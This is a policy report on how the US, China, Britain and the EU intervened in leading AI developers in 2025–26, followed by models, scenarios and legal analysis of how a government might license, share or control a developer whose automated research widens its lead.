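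California and Delaware also used charity law to influence who controls OpenAI. The company began as a charity, and the two states' attorneys general supervise charitable assets. OpenAI planned to free its business from the charity's control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. In October they let it reorganise on condition that the charity kept the power to appoint the business's directors. This was probably the largest change any government made to the structure of a leading AI developer in these two years.

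### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon and Anthropic later disagreed over how the military could use Claude, the company's family of models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the facts as a court later set them out. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, by then titled secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

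Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Newspapers reported that he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president some power to direct private production. He also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk. These threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth was proposing both to force Anthropic to supply Claude and to ban Claude as a danger to the department.

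Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Hegseth made the formal risk determination on 3 March, a week after meeting Amodei. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

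Congress wrote the supply-chain laws mainly with foreign suppliers in mind, such as the Russian software company Kaspersky. The Pentagon relied on two of these laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In August, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the same court found that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

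The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's position (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any company that keeps updating its models has a similar ability, so the government could use the same reasoning against OpenAI or Google.

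The two rulings concern different laws, and the government needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The company also warned that American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

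In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court grants few requests for full-court review. The September ruling still stood when Morse wrote on 20 November.

Anthropic has already lost time with this customer, whatever the court does. The 180-day period ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the ruling.

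### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government access to AI models before their release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone who was not an American national.

The order reached people inside the United States because export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.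 A company without such checks would find it hard to exclude only foreigners.

Outsiders could not assess the order properly because the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* had to rely on Anthropic's description, which said the order cited "national security authorities". Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, reports that the concerns were about the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back early under a separate government approval.

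The order lasted 18 days. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which also covered access by foreigners in the United States. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records the directive as terminated, not just paused. Customers could use Fable 5 again from 1 July.

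The White House asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a CNN report carried in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). OpenAI had a strong reason to take the request seriously because it had just seen what Commerce could do to Anthropic. The limits did not set a lasting pattern for public releases, since customers could use both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

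The US government may also have intervened in ways the public never heard about. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realised. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, but he doesn't name any. If he is right, a list of public orders understates how much control the government already has over releases.

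### The September accord

Trump announced a voluntary accord with the industry on 29 September, two months after AI workers published their letter about pacing development. The signers included Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

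The companies promised to maintain "robust internal controls" and have an independent auditor test them. A committee of each company's board would study the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Courts can't enforce a moral obligation, but the accord stated that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

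Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Ferguson's agency would normally investigate an AI company for shutting out competitors, but he now also sits on a body whose stated aim is to keep America ahead in AI. In earlier antitrust cases, security departments usually had to lobby the enforcers from outside.

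### Cryptography research

The government's most far-reaching request concerned what the companies could study. According to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI discovered flaws in some of the mathematics behind internet encryption while testing unreleased models. VandeHei reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

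The NSA asked leading AI developers to pause their work on AI-powered cryptography. The New York Times reported this on 3 December, after the pauses had begun. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter. One said Anthropic had paused such work in October. Both said that Google had almost stopped its research in November and that OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

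Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement, dated 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is an odd argument for companies that had stopped willingly, so they may have disagreed with the NSA more than they could say in public.

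Sam Altman was more supportive of the government. He said on a podcast the next day that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that officials were right to decide who sees what and when.

The NSA is now considering more formal restrictions and has shared proposals with the companies. People in the industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any important finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be binding rules, who would enforce them or how many companies they would cover. If the government requires clearances, the requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried to control the export of encryption software and eventually failed.

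The clearance rule would be awkward for companies that employ many foreign researchers. According to one of Reuters' sources, some cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

Soghoian's objection is strongest if rivals are close behind. One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates cover general ability, and Chinese models could be further behind in code-breaking. The pause may have given defenders more time. The NSA publicly urged organisations to move to the newer encryption on 2 December, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than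 they had intended.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the department that had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk was also relying on the company's cooperation over one of its most sensitive discoveries.

### Proposals for public ownership

The Trump administration had already taken a large stake in Intel. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business links to China. Fifteen days later, Intel agreed to sell the government about 10% of its shares for $8.9 billion, and Tan kept his job.

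The administration paid for its stake in Intel without new money from Congress, using $5.7 billion in grants it had promised Intel but not yet handed over and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so it did not gain day-to-day control. It also got the right to buy another 5% of Intel if the company gave up majority control of its factories, which gave the government some protection against their sale.

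Intel was struggling and needed money, so it is an imperfect model for an AI leader. But in June 2026, Trump talked about the government taking stakes in AI companies. By 6 June his administration was reportedly discussing a stake in OpenAI, though the two sides had not settled the details (Chen, 2026, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*).

A more specific proposal emerged on 2 July. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks amid rising political pressure on the company. According to the CNN report, each leading American AI company would put 5% of its shares into one public fund. The fund might resemble Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its March funding round, so its contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion.

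Altman argued that this would let the public share in the gains from AI. OpenAI had suggested a public wealth fund in April, so the idea was not just a reaction to the White House's limits on GPT-5.6. But OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it had an interest in good relations with officials who could delay its products. A 5% holding would not by itself give the government control over any of the companies.

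Senator Bernie Sanders went ten times further with a bill for a 50% public stake. Half of OpenAI alone would have been worth $426 billion at its March valuation. A stake that size could give the government real power over the company, depending on the shares' voting rights.

Proposals for public ownership also met resistance from people who want little government control over the industry, including David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's adviser on AI, and Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst. One difficulty is that a government with shares would earn more when the companies released popular products, even ones its security officials wanted to hold back. It might also be tempted to protect the companies it partly owned from newer competitors. A fund that held 5% of every leading company would have less reason to favour one of them, but it could still favour all of them over a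 start-up.

The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear in July whether OpenAI's rivals supported it. No deal appears to have followed by early December, and Sanders's bill has not become law. The September accord dealt with auditing and internal controls, not ownership.

### China, Britain and the European Union

China's government has considerable influence over its AI companies without owning the leading ones. After the campaign against Ant and Alibaba, Beijing needed private technology firms to invest again. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma and Liang Wenfeng to a meeting of entrepreneurs. Liang founded the AI developer DeepSeek, which had become internationally famous weeks earlier.

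Since 2023, China has required developers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. This gives regulators a routine way to hold back a product, whereas the American government had to improvise with export law.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told AI executives to avoid visiting the United States, partly because the officials feared the executives might reveal sensitive information. In September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The aim was to make the companies depend less on American suppliers.

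Government guidance can hold a company back. The Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. It remained a private company, but it lost time on a decision its engineers might not have made alone.

The Chinese government can also try to keep a company's technology under Chinese control. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved the business to Singapore. The review covered export controls and the rules on overseas investment. By June, the United States was using some of the same powers on its own companies.

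On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. The trade publication Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law. The compact is still a proposal and does not bind any developer.

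The European Union has gone further with binding rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. As in California, the duties apply above a certain scale, so two companies with equally powerful models must both comply.

### What prompted the interventions

The American measures were fast, and most left few formal traces.

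| Measure | Power used | Who decided | Speed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | Purchase with existing federal funds | Trump and Intel | 15 days from Trump's attack on Tan to the deal | Completed in August 2025 |
| Ban on Claude in Pentagon systems | Procurement law | Hegseth | 7 days from the meeting with Amodei | Upheld on appeal; Anthropic seeks a rehearing |
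| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | Commerce Department | Immediate effect; lasted 18 days | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Request | White House | Before the launch | OpenAI has released newer models |
| Pause in cryptography research | Request | NSA | Private talks since summer; pauses from October | Reportedly continuing; stricter rules under discussion |
| Public stake in OpenAI | Negotiation | No decision | Talks reported since June | No announced deal |

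Anthropic angered the Pentagon by refusing a contract term. The Commerce Department worried about cybersecurity safeguards, and the NSA worried about code-breaking. Officials did not say in any of these cases that one company had simply got too far ahead of the others.

The export order comes closest to a response to one company's lead, because it singled out Anthropic soon after the company made large advances in finding software flaws. But the White House also restricted GPT-5.6 within weeks, and the cryptography request went to three companies that were making progress at about the same time. The government seems to have been reacting to dangerous abilities wherever they appeared, more than to any one company's lead. Still, only companies near the front are likely to have such abilities, so a firm that pulled far ahead would probably face this kind of attention first.

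Officials also seemed more worried about China catching up with America than about one American company outpacing another. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the cryptography work. If that is the main fear, the government has a reason to protect a leading company's secrets while restricting what the company can do with them.

The Pentagon could cut off Anthropic because it had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the department on the same day. Replacing Claude was inconvenient, but the department thought it could do so within six months. It would have been in a much weaker position if no other company could do the work. The dispute is therefore good evidence that the American government will punish a useful supplier, but we can't infer much from it about how the government would treat an indispensable one.

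Competition authorities did much less. In January 2025 the FTC published a study of the large investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made in OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency warned that such deals could make it harder for other AI developers to get compute and engineers, but ordered no changes. In March Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

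The nearest thing to compulsory licensing is the Google search judgment, which could give OpenAI some of Google's search data but none of its AI models. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority told Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. The order protected the chatbots' access to Meta's customers but did not require Meta to share its own models.

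## Models, exercises and scenarios of a research lead that grows

No government has yet dealt with an AI developer whose own systems steadily widened its lead. Researchers have modeled mathematically how such a lead could grow, and they have used games and fictional scenarios to explore how officials would respond. The models are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter, because nobody can yet measure most of their inputs.

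### Why automated research might accelerate

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the point where AI can replace every human researcher at a company. They imagine 30 AI systems for each researcher, all as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. They ask how quickly the company's software would improve if its compute stayed fixed, where "software" means everything that makes AI better apart from more compute.

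In their model, progress keeps speeding up if r, which equals λα/β, is above 1. Here β is how quickly improvements get harder to find, λ is how well research divides among many workers, and α is the weight of labour, as opposed to experiments, in producing results. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before, and this factor is below 1 when r is above 1.

Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, not far above that threshold. If λα were 0.6 and β were 0.5, for example, r would be 1.2 and each doubling would take about 7% less time than the last. The company would need ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, to halve the time a doubling takes.

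The initial jump in speed, when the company first puts its automated researchers to work, matters more. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–24, with a median of 8. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold jump would produce about four years of progress at the recent pace in one year, even with no new chips.

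They conclude that the company would have about a 60% chance of making more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of making more than ten years of progress in that time. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. Their estimate is conservative in holding compute fixed, but they also assume that the company never pauses for safety checks or legal advice.

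### What could slow the leader

Davidson and Houlden assume that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, a company with millions of automated researchers might spend much of its time waiting for chips.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that research is also limited by steps that must happen in sequence. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements one after another. AI training has similar steps. Copies of one model also tend to share the same biases, so a thousand copies may explore far fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

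Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a company can use at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise the ceiling. If it rises as fast as the supply of automated researchers, progress explodes as in the older models. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology, the explosion takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

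Trammell still expects automation to speed up research a great deal, partly because AI copies can share code and results without years of training. He is uncertain how large the speedup could get because hardly anyone has studied its limit. He suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work.

The Institute for Progress adds that data could run short, or that gains in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to work without clear answers. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is transforming research jobs but argues against a sudden takeoff. It describes two or three companies consolidating into an oligopoly, in which no single firm would have a decisive lead.

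Neither side has good data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the evidence in the debate is weaker than most people realise, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. They recommended experiments, as Trammell does.

### How much rivals can copy

Even if the leader's research accelerates, its lead depends partly on how much rivals learn from it. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho considers whether a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can keep up. Gaps this large already exist. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

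Rivals can try to work out how the leader's product works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Rivals can also train their models on answers from the leader's model, a method often called distillation. Ho guesses that distillation makes a rival's compute go several times as far, but less than ten times. The leader can also copy good ideas from its rivals.

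So far, copying and independent research have kept the followers fairly close. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and that models with published weights have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. In May, Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This suggests that a general lead can shrink quickly, though the benchmarks don't show that Amodei was wrong about cyber capabilities.

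*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) covers 12 developers and finds that they improved most in the categories where they had lagged furthest behind. This is consistent with developers copying their rivals but doesn't prove it. They may have been fixing their own faults, since they caught up mainly where they were weak, not simply where a rival was unusually strong. Also, a model that scored badly by chance would tend to be followed by one that scored higher.

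Copying would become harder if the leader kept its best models to itself, because rivals could no longer train on those models' answers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that have agreed to slow down, where each sees what the other has built only after a delay. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting.

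### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that rivals make one year of ordinary progress each year and the leader moves s times as fast. The gap between them, G, is measured in years of ordinary progress. Rivals close the gap by copying at a rate c, so that

dG/dt = (s − 1) − cG

Suppose the leader starts half a year ahead and moves three times as fast as its rivals, a modest speed advantage by Davidson and Houlden's estimates. If nobody copies, the gap grows by two years every year, reaching 2.5 years after one year and 10.5 after five. If the copying rate c is 1, copying on its own would close about 63% of a gap in a year. In that case the gap grows more and more slowly and settles at two years, where the rivals gain as much from copying as the leader gains from its extra speed.

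A government could try to stop the leader and wait for its rivals to catch up. The table shows how large the gap would be when the government acted, and how long the rivals would then need to close it.

| Government acts after | Gap without copying | Time to catch a stopped leader | Gap with c = 1 | Time to catch a stopped leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.67 years | 8 months | 0.62 years | 6 months |
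| 1 year | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.45 years | 11 months |
| 5 years | 10.5 years | 10.5 years | 1.99 years | 13 months |

If rivals can't copy the leader's research, the gap is about 16 times as large after five years as after one month, compared with about three times as large if they can. A five-year antitrust case, like several past ones, would therefore let the gap grow much more if the leader could keep its research secret. An order that takes effect in days, like the one that suspended Fable 5, would come before the gap had grown much in either case.

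If the government makes the leader license all its existing technology, and rivals can use it immediately, G falls to zero, but the leader still moves three times as fast. Without copying, the leader regains its half-year lead in three months and is two years ahead after a year. With copying at c = 1, it regains that lead in about three and a half months and is 1.26 years ahead after a year. A later licence removes a larger gap, but the gap grows back just as quickly.

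The government could instead make the leader share its automated researchers and enough compute to run them. If this made rivals as fast as the leader, s would fall to 1 and the gap would stop growing. If partial sharing let rivals move at two ordinary years per year while the leader still moved at three, the gap would grow by one year a year without copying, or settle at one year with copying. Sharing would not remove the existing gap, so a government that wanted to close it quickly would need the licence as well. It would also have to keep making the leader share, since the leader would soon build better automated researchers.

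The example's biggest simplification is that it keeps s fixed, though rivals may automate their own research too. If a rival with as much compute did so six months after the leader, the leader would have made 1.5 years of progress in those six months and the rival half a year. The original half-year gap would then have grown to 1.5 years, and it would stay there if both kept moving at three times the ordinary pace. If progress kept accelerating, the leader would get further ahead even though the rival was still six months behind by the calendar.

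The present race also makes s and c hard to estimate. A steady seven-month gap would fit if nobody copied and everyone moved at the same speed, but it would fit equally well if the leader were about 1.6 times as fast as its rivals and c = 1. In the second case, the gap would start to widen as soon as the leader prevented copying.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses the same kind of equation to study how long one country can pause while another keeps going. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from copying. Copying yields less as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

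The 12-month catch-up time shrinks if both countries keep buying chips during the pause. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months, and after two years it needs only 5.7. A government that takes ten months to notice the cheating would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81% follows from those assumptions.

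### Games and fictional scenarios

These equations don't show what a government would choose to do, so some researchers have tried to find out by asking people to play officials and company executives. In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and others, teams represent governments and AI companies and decide how to spend their resources as the technology advances. The organisers reviewed 43 games played over four years. They reported that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. These findings are based on facilitators' observations, and there was no comparison group.

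RAND, an American policy research institute, runs "Day After" exercises in which participants play senior national security officials in a sudden crisis. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, published in 2025, they face a wave of cyberattacks from an unclear source. This is good practice for an emergency, but we can learn little from it about how officials would treat a company that was simply too far ahead.

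In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a story that draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional American developer called OpenBrain automates its research, and Chinese spies steal one of its models. The White House tightens security and places its own people inside the company, but holds off on nationalising it.

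In one of the story's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to take most of the compute of OpenBrain's American rivals and give it to OpenBrain, which raises the company's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. In the worked example's terms, this raises s. The government does the opposite of what the American government did to Bell and Xerox because it fears China more than it fears one company's power at home.

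In AI 2027, the median path from an AI that codes better than any human to a superintelligent AI researcher takes eight months. Davidson and Houlden give roughly a 20% chance that progress would be faster than this, so they regard the scenario as aggressive but possible.

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, has since published a more cooperative scenario called Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. Gan's model suggests that a five-year pause could be hard to sustain. In its main example, both countries have reason to keep their promises for only about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. But Gan had to invent the values each country places on survival and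 control, so these durations are not predictions.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four possible futures:

- governments mostly leave AI companies alone;
- the US government runs a national project and tries to control AI development worldwide;
- countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage;
- countries build the means to halt dangerous AI work together, and eventually use them.

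Barnett and Scher don't think the first of their four futures would last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. A national project would limit the spread of dangerous models, but they rate the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high. These ratings are their own judgements, and they work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. They give no probabilities for the four futures.

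These exercises should not count as separate pieces of evidence. The designers decide what the players know, how fast AI improves and which crisis arrives. Players who sign up for a game about AI also tend to take its dangers seriously already, and they don't risk losing an election or a fortune if they make a bad move. The same small group may also supply several of the inputs. The AI Futures Project, for example, wrote AI 2027 and Plan A and provided the main numbers for Gan's model. A game can still reveal an option that nobody had considered, but the number of games that end in a government takeover is very weak evidence of how likely one is.

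### The soft nationalisation debate

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would bring the leading AI developers into a single project like the Manhattan Project. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, replied that year that soft nationalisation was more likely. They expected the government to increase its control over developers as its security concerns grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

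Cheng and Katzke based their case partly on the practical obstacles to government ownership. Private investors had already put more than $1 trillion into the industry. Google and Microsoft had tied their AI work closely to the rest of their businesses, and buying a company the size of Nvidia would have been extremely hard. The government could also get most of what it wanted without ownership, since it cares most about uses such as cyber operations and weapons. They listed 13 groups of measures, including limits on who may use a model, security requirements for staff, classification of research and share purchases.

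Critics objected that this treated AI like an ordinary industry. A government that really feared superintelligence might disregard legal and financial problems that look decisive today. Others think the state would intervene well before any company became powerful enough to decide the future on its own. A defender of the soft version can answer that even a frightened government may gain little from owning a company it already controls.

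Cheng and Katzke's account fits the events of 2025 and 2026 rather well, including the export order against Anthropic and the talks about shares in OpenAI. But their 13 groups of measures cover nearly everything a government might do, so some matches were almost inevitable. The account would have been more impressive if it had predicted which measure would come first or what would trigger it.

Their account also assumes there is time to escalate. If officials took two to five years to add controls, then without copying the gap in the worked example would grow from half a year to between 4.5 and 10.5 years. By then, full ownership might look more attractive than it did at the start, or the government might no longer have anyone able to check what the company told it.

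Paul Triolo, who writes about technology policy and China, set out a more definite sequence in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* in the summer of 2026. In it, the government first uses reporting rules and tests to get more information from developers. It then requires its permission for some releases. After that, it brings the developers into classified work and directs part of their computing capacity. It considers seizing a company only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs.

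Triolo names four things that could push Washington further along this path: a model crosses a recognised threshold in hacking, biology or automated research; officials learn too late about a major advance; the armed forces come to depend on a model; or China makes a breakthrough. Late discovery is the most closely tied to a growing lead, because that lead would probably appear first in unreleased models.

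Triolo's stages are more useful as a list of government powers than as a timetable. The early stages were hardly predictions, since Washington had already begun voluntary testing and restricted Fable 5 when his essay appeared. Events also don't always follow his order. The Pentagon was already using Claude in classified work in early 2026, months before the Commerce Department restricted a release, and it then banned Claude instead of binding Anthropic more closely.

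Other writers disagree about what would start a takeover. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) expects nationalisation to begin with share purchases, subsidies and dependence on government contracts. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. This is a recommendation rather than a prediction, but after the Intel deal a rescue seems at least as plausible as the seizure of a thriving company.

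The Chinese government might have even less need to take over an AI company. Triolo argues that Beijing can already steer developers through licences, government purchases and access to compute, and that a seizure could drive away the engineers who make a company worth controlling. He thinks Beijing might go further if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if an American developer crossed a dangerous threshold first. Each government could also mistake the other's controls for preparations for war and tighten its own in response.

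## What licensing, separation or control would mean for an AI developer

The remedies used in earlier cases would work differently on an AI developer. Bell's patents were public documents and its telephone lines ran to known addresses, so a court could specify exactly what Bell had to share or give up. An AI developer's lead consists mostly of files, unpublished methods and the people who know how to use them, along with many chips.

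### Licensing a secret

A licence to an AI developer's patents would be worth little, because developers keep the important parts secret. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that AI progress comes largely from better data, big computing budgets, management and know-how, which a patent application can seldom cover. Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights either, since a mathematical process produces them without a human author. Developers therefore rely on trade secrets.

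A government could order a developer to share some parts of an AI system and not others. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat the parts separately because opening each one involves different trade-offs.

| What the leader would share | What a rival could do with it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model at once, given enough chips | They don't show how to build the next model |
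| Training code | Repeat much of the training process | The code fits one company's hardware and tools |
| Unpublished methods | Improve its own next model | Researchers have never written many of them down |
| Training data | Train a similar model | It may include users' conversations and material licensed from publishers |
| Compute | Run more experiments and more AI researchers | The leader loses every chip it hands over |

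If a model could automate research, its weights would be far more valuable to a rival. The American companies that got the Buna patents still had to learn how to make the rubber. A rival that got the weights could put the model to work on its own problems straight away, so the weights would provide some of the know-how that older licences left out. Licensing might work better for AI than it did for rubber in this respect.

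The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Musser notes that courts have left it unclear whether patents count as such property, but the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets do. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret data on its pesticides while the law promised confidentiality. The Court ruled that the agency had to compensate Monsanto if it used the data to approve competitors' products. An AI developer's secrets may therefore have stronger constitutional protection than Bell's patents did.

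A developer forced to disclose its trade secrets could claim enormous compensation, because a trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public. When Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, one appeals judge thought this would completely destroy their property rights in that information. Licensing the secrets to a few companies that had promised secrecy would do less damage. Musser recommends letting an arbitrator set the payment, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*. The government could argue that it owes nothing because it is responding to an emergency, but no court has considered that argument in a case about AI.

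Courts have more freedom when a firm has broken antitrust law, but even then a free licence is hard to impose. In *Hartford-Empire v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court found that makers of glass machinery had broken the law but still let them charge reasonable royalties. Bell licensed its patents for free because it had agreed to a settlement.

Some sharing could be voluntary. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) worries that fear of antitrust suits keeps developers from useful cooperation on safety. The president can already approve some agreements between companies and protect the participants from such suits. But the leading developer is unlikely to volunteer the research that keeps it ahead.

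### The safety cost of sharing

If a company kept making transistors after losing its licence, Bell could sue and a court could order it to stop production. A company that loses its licence to a model's weights can keep a hidden copy, and no inspector can be sure of finding it. As *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, people with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, often with very little compute.

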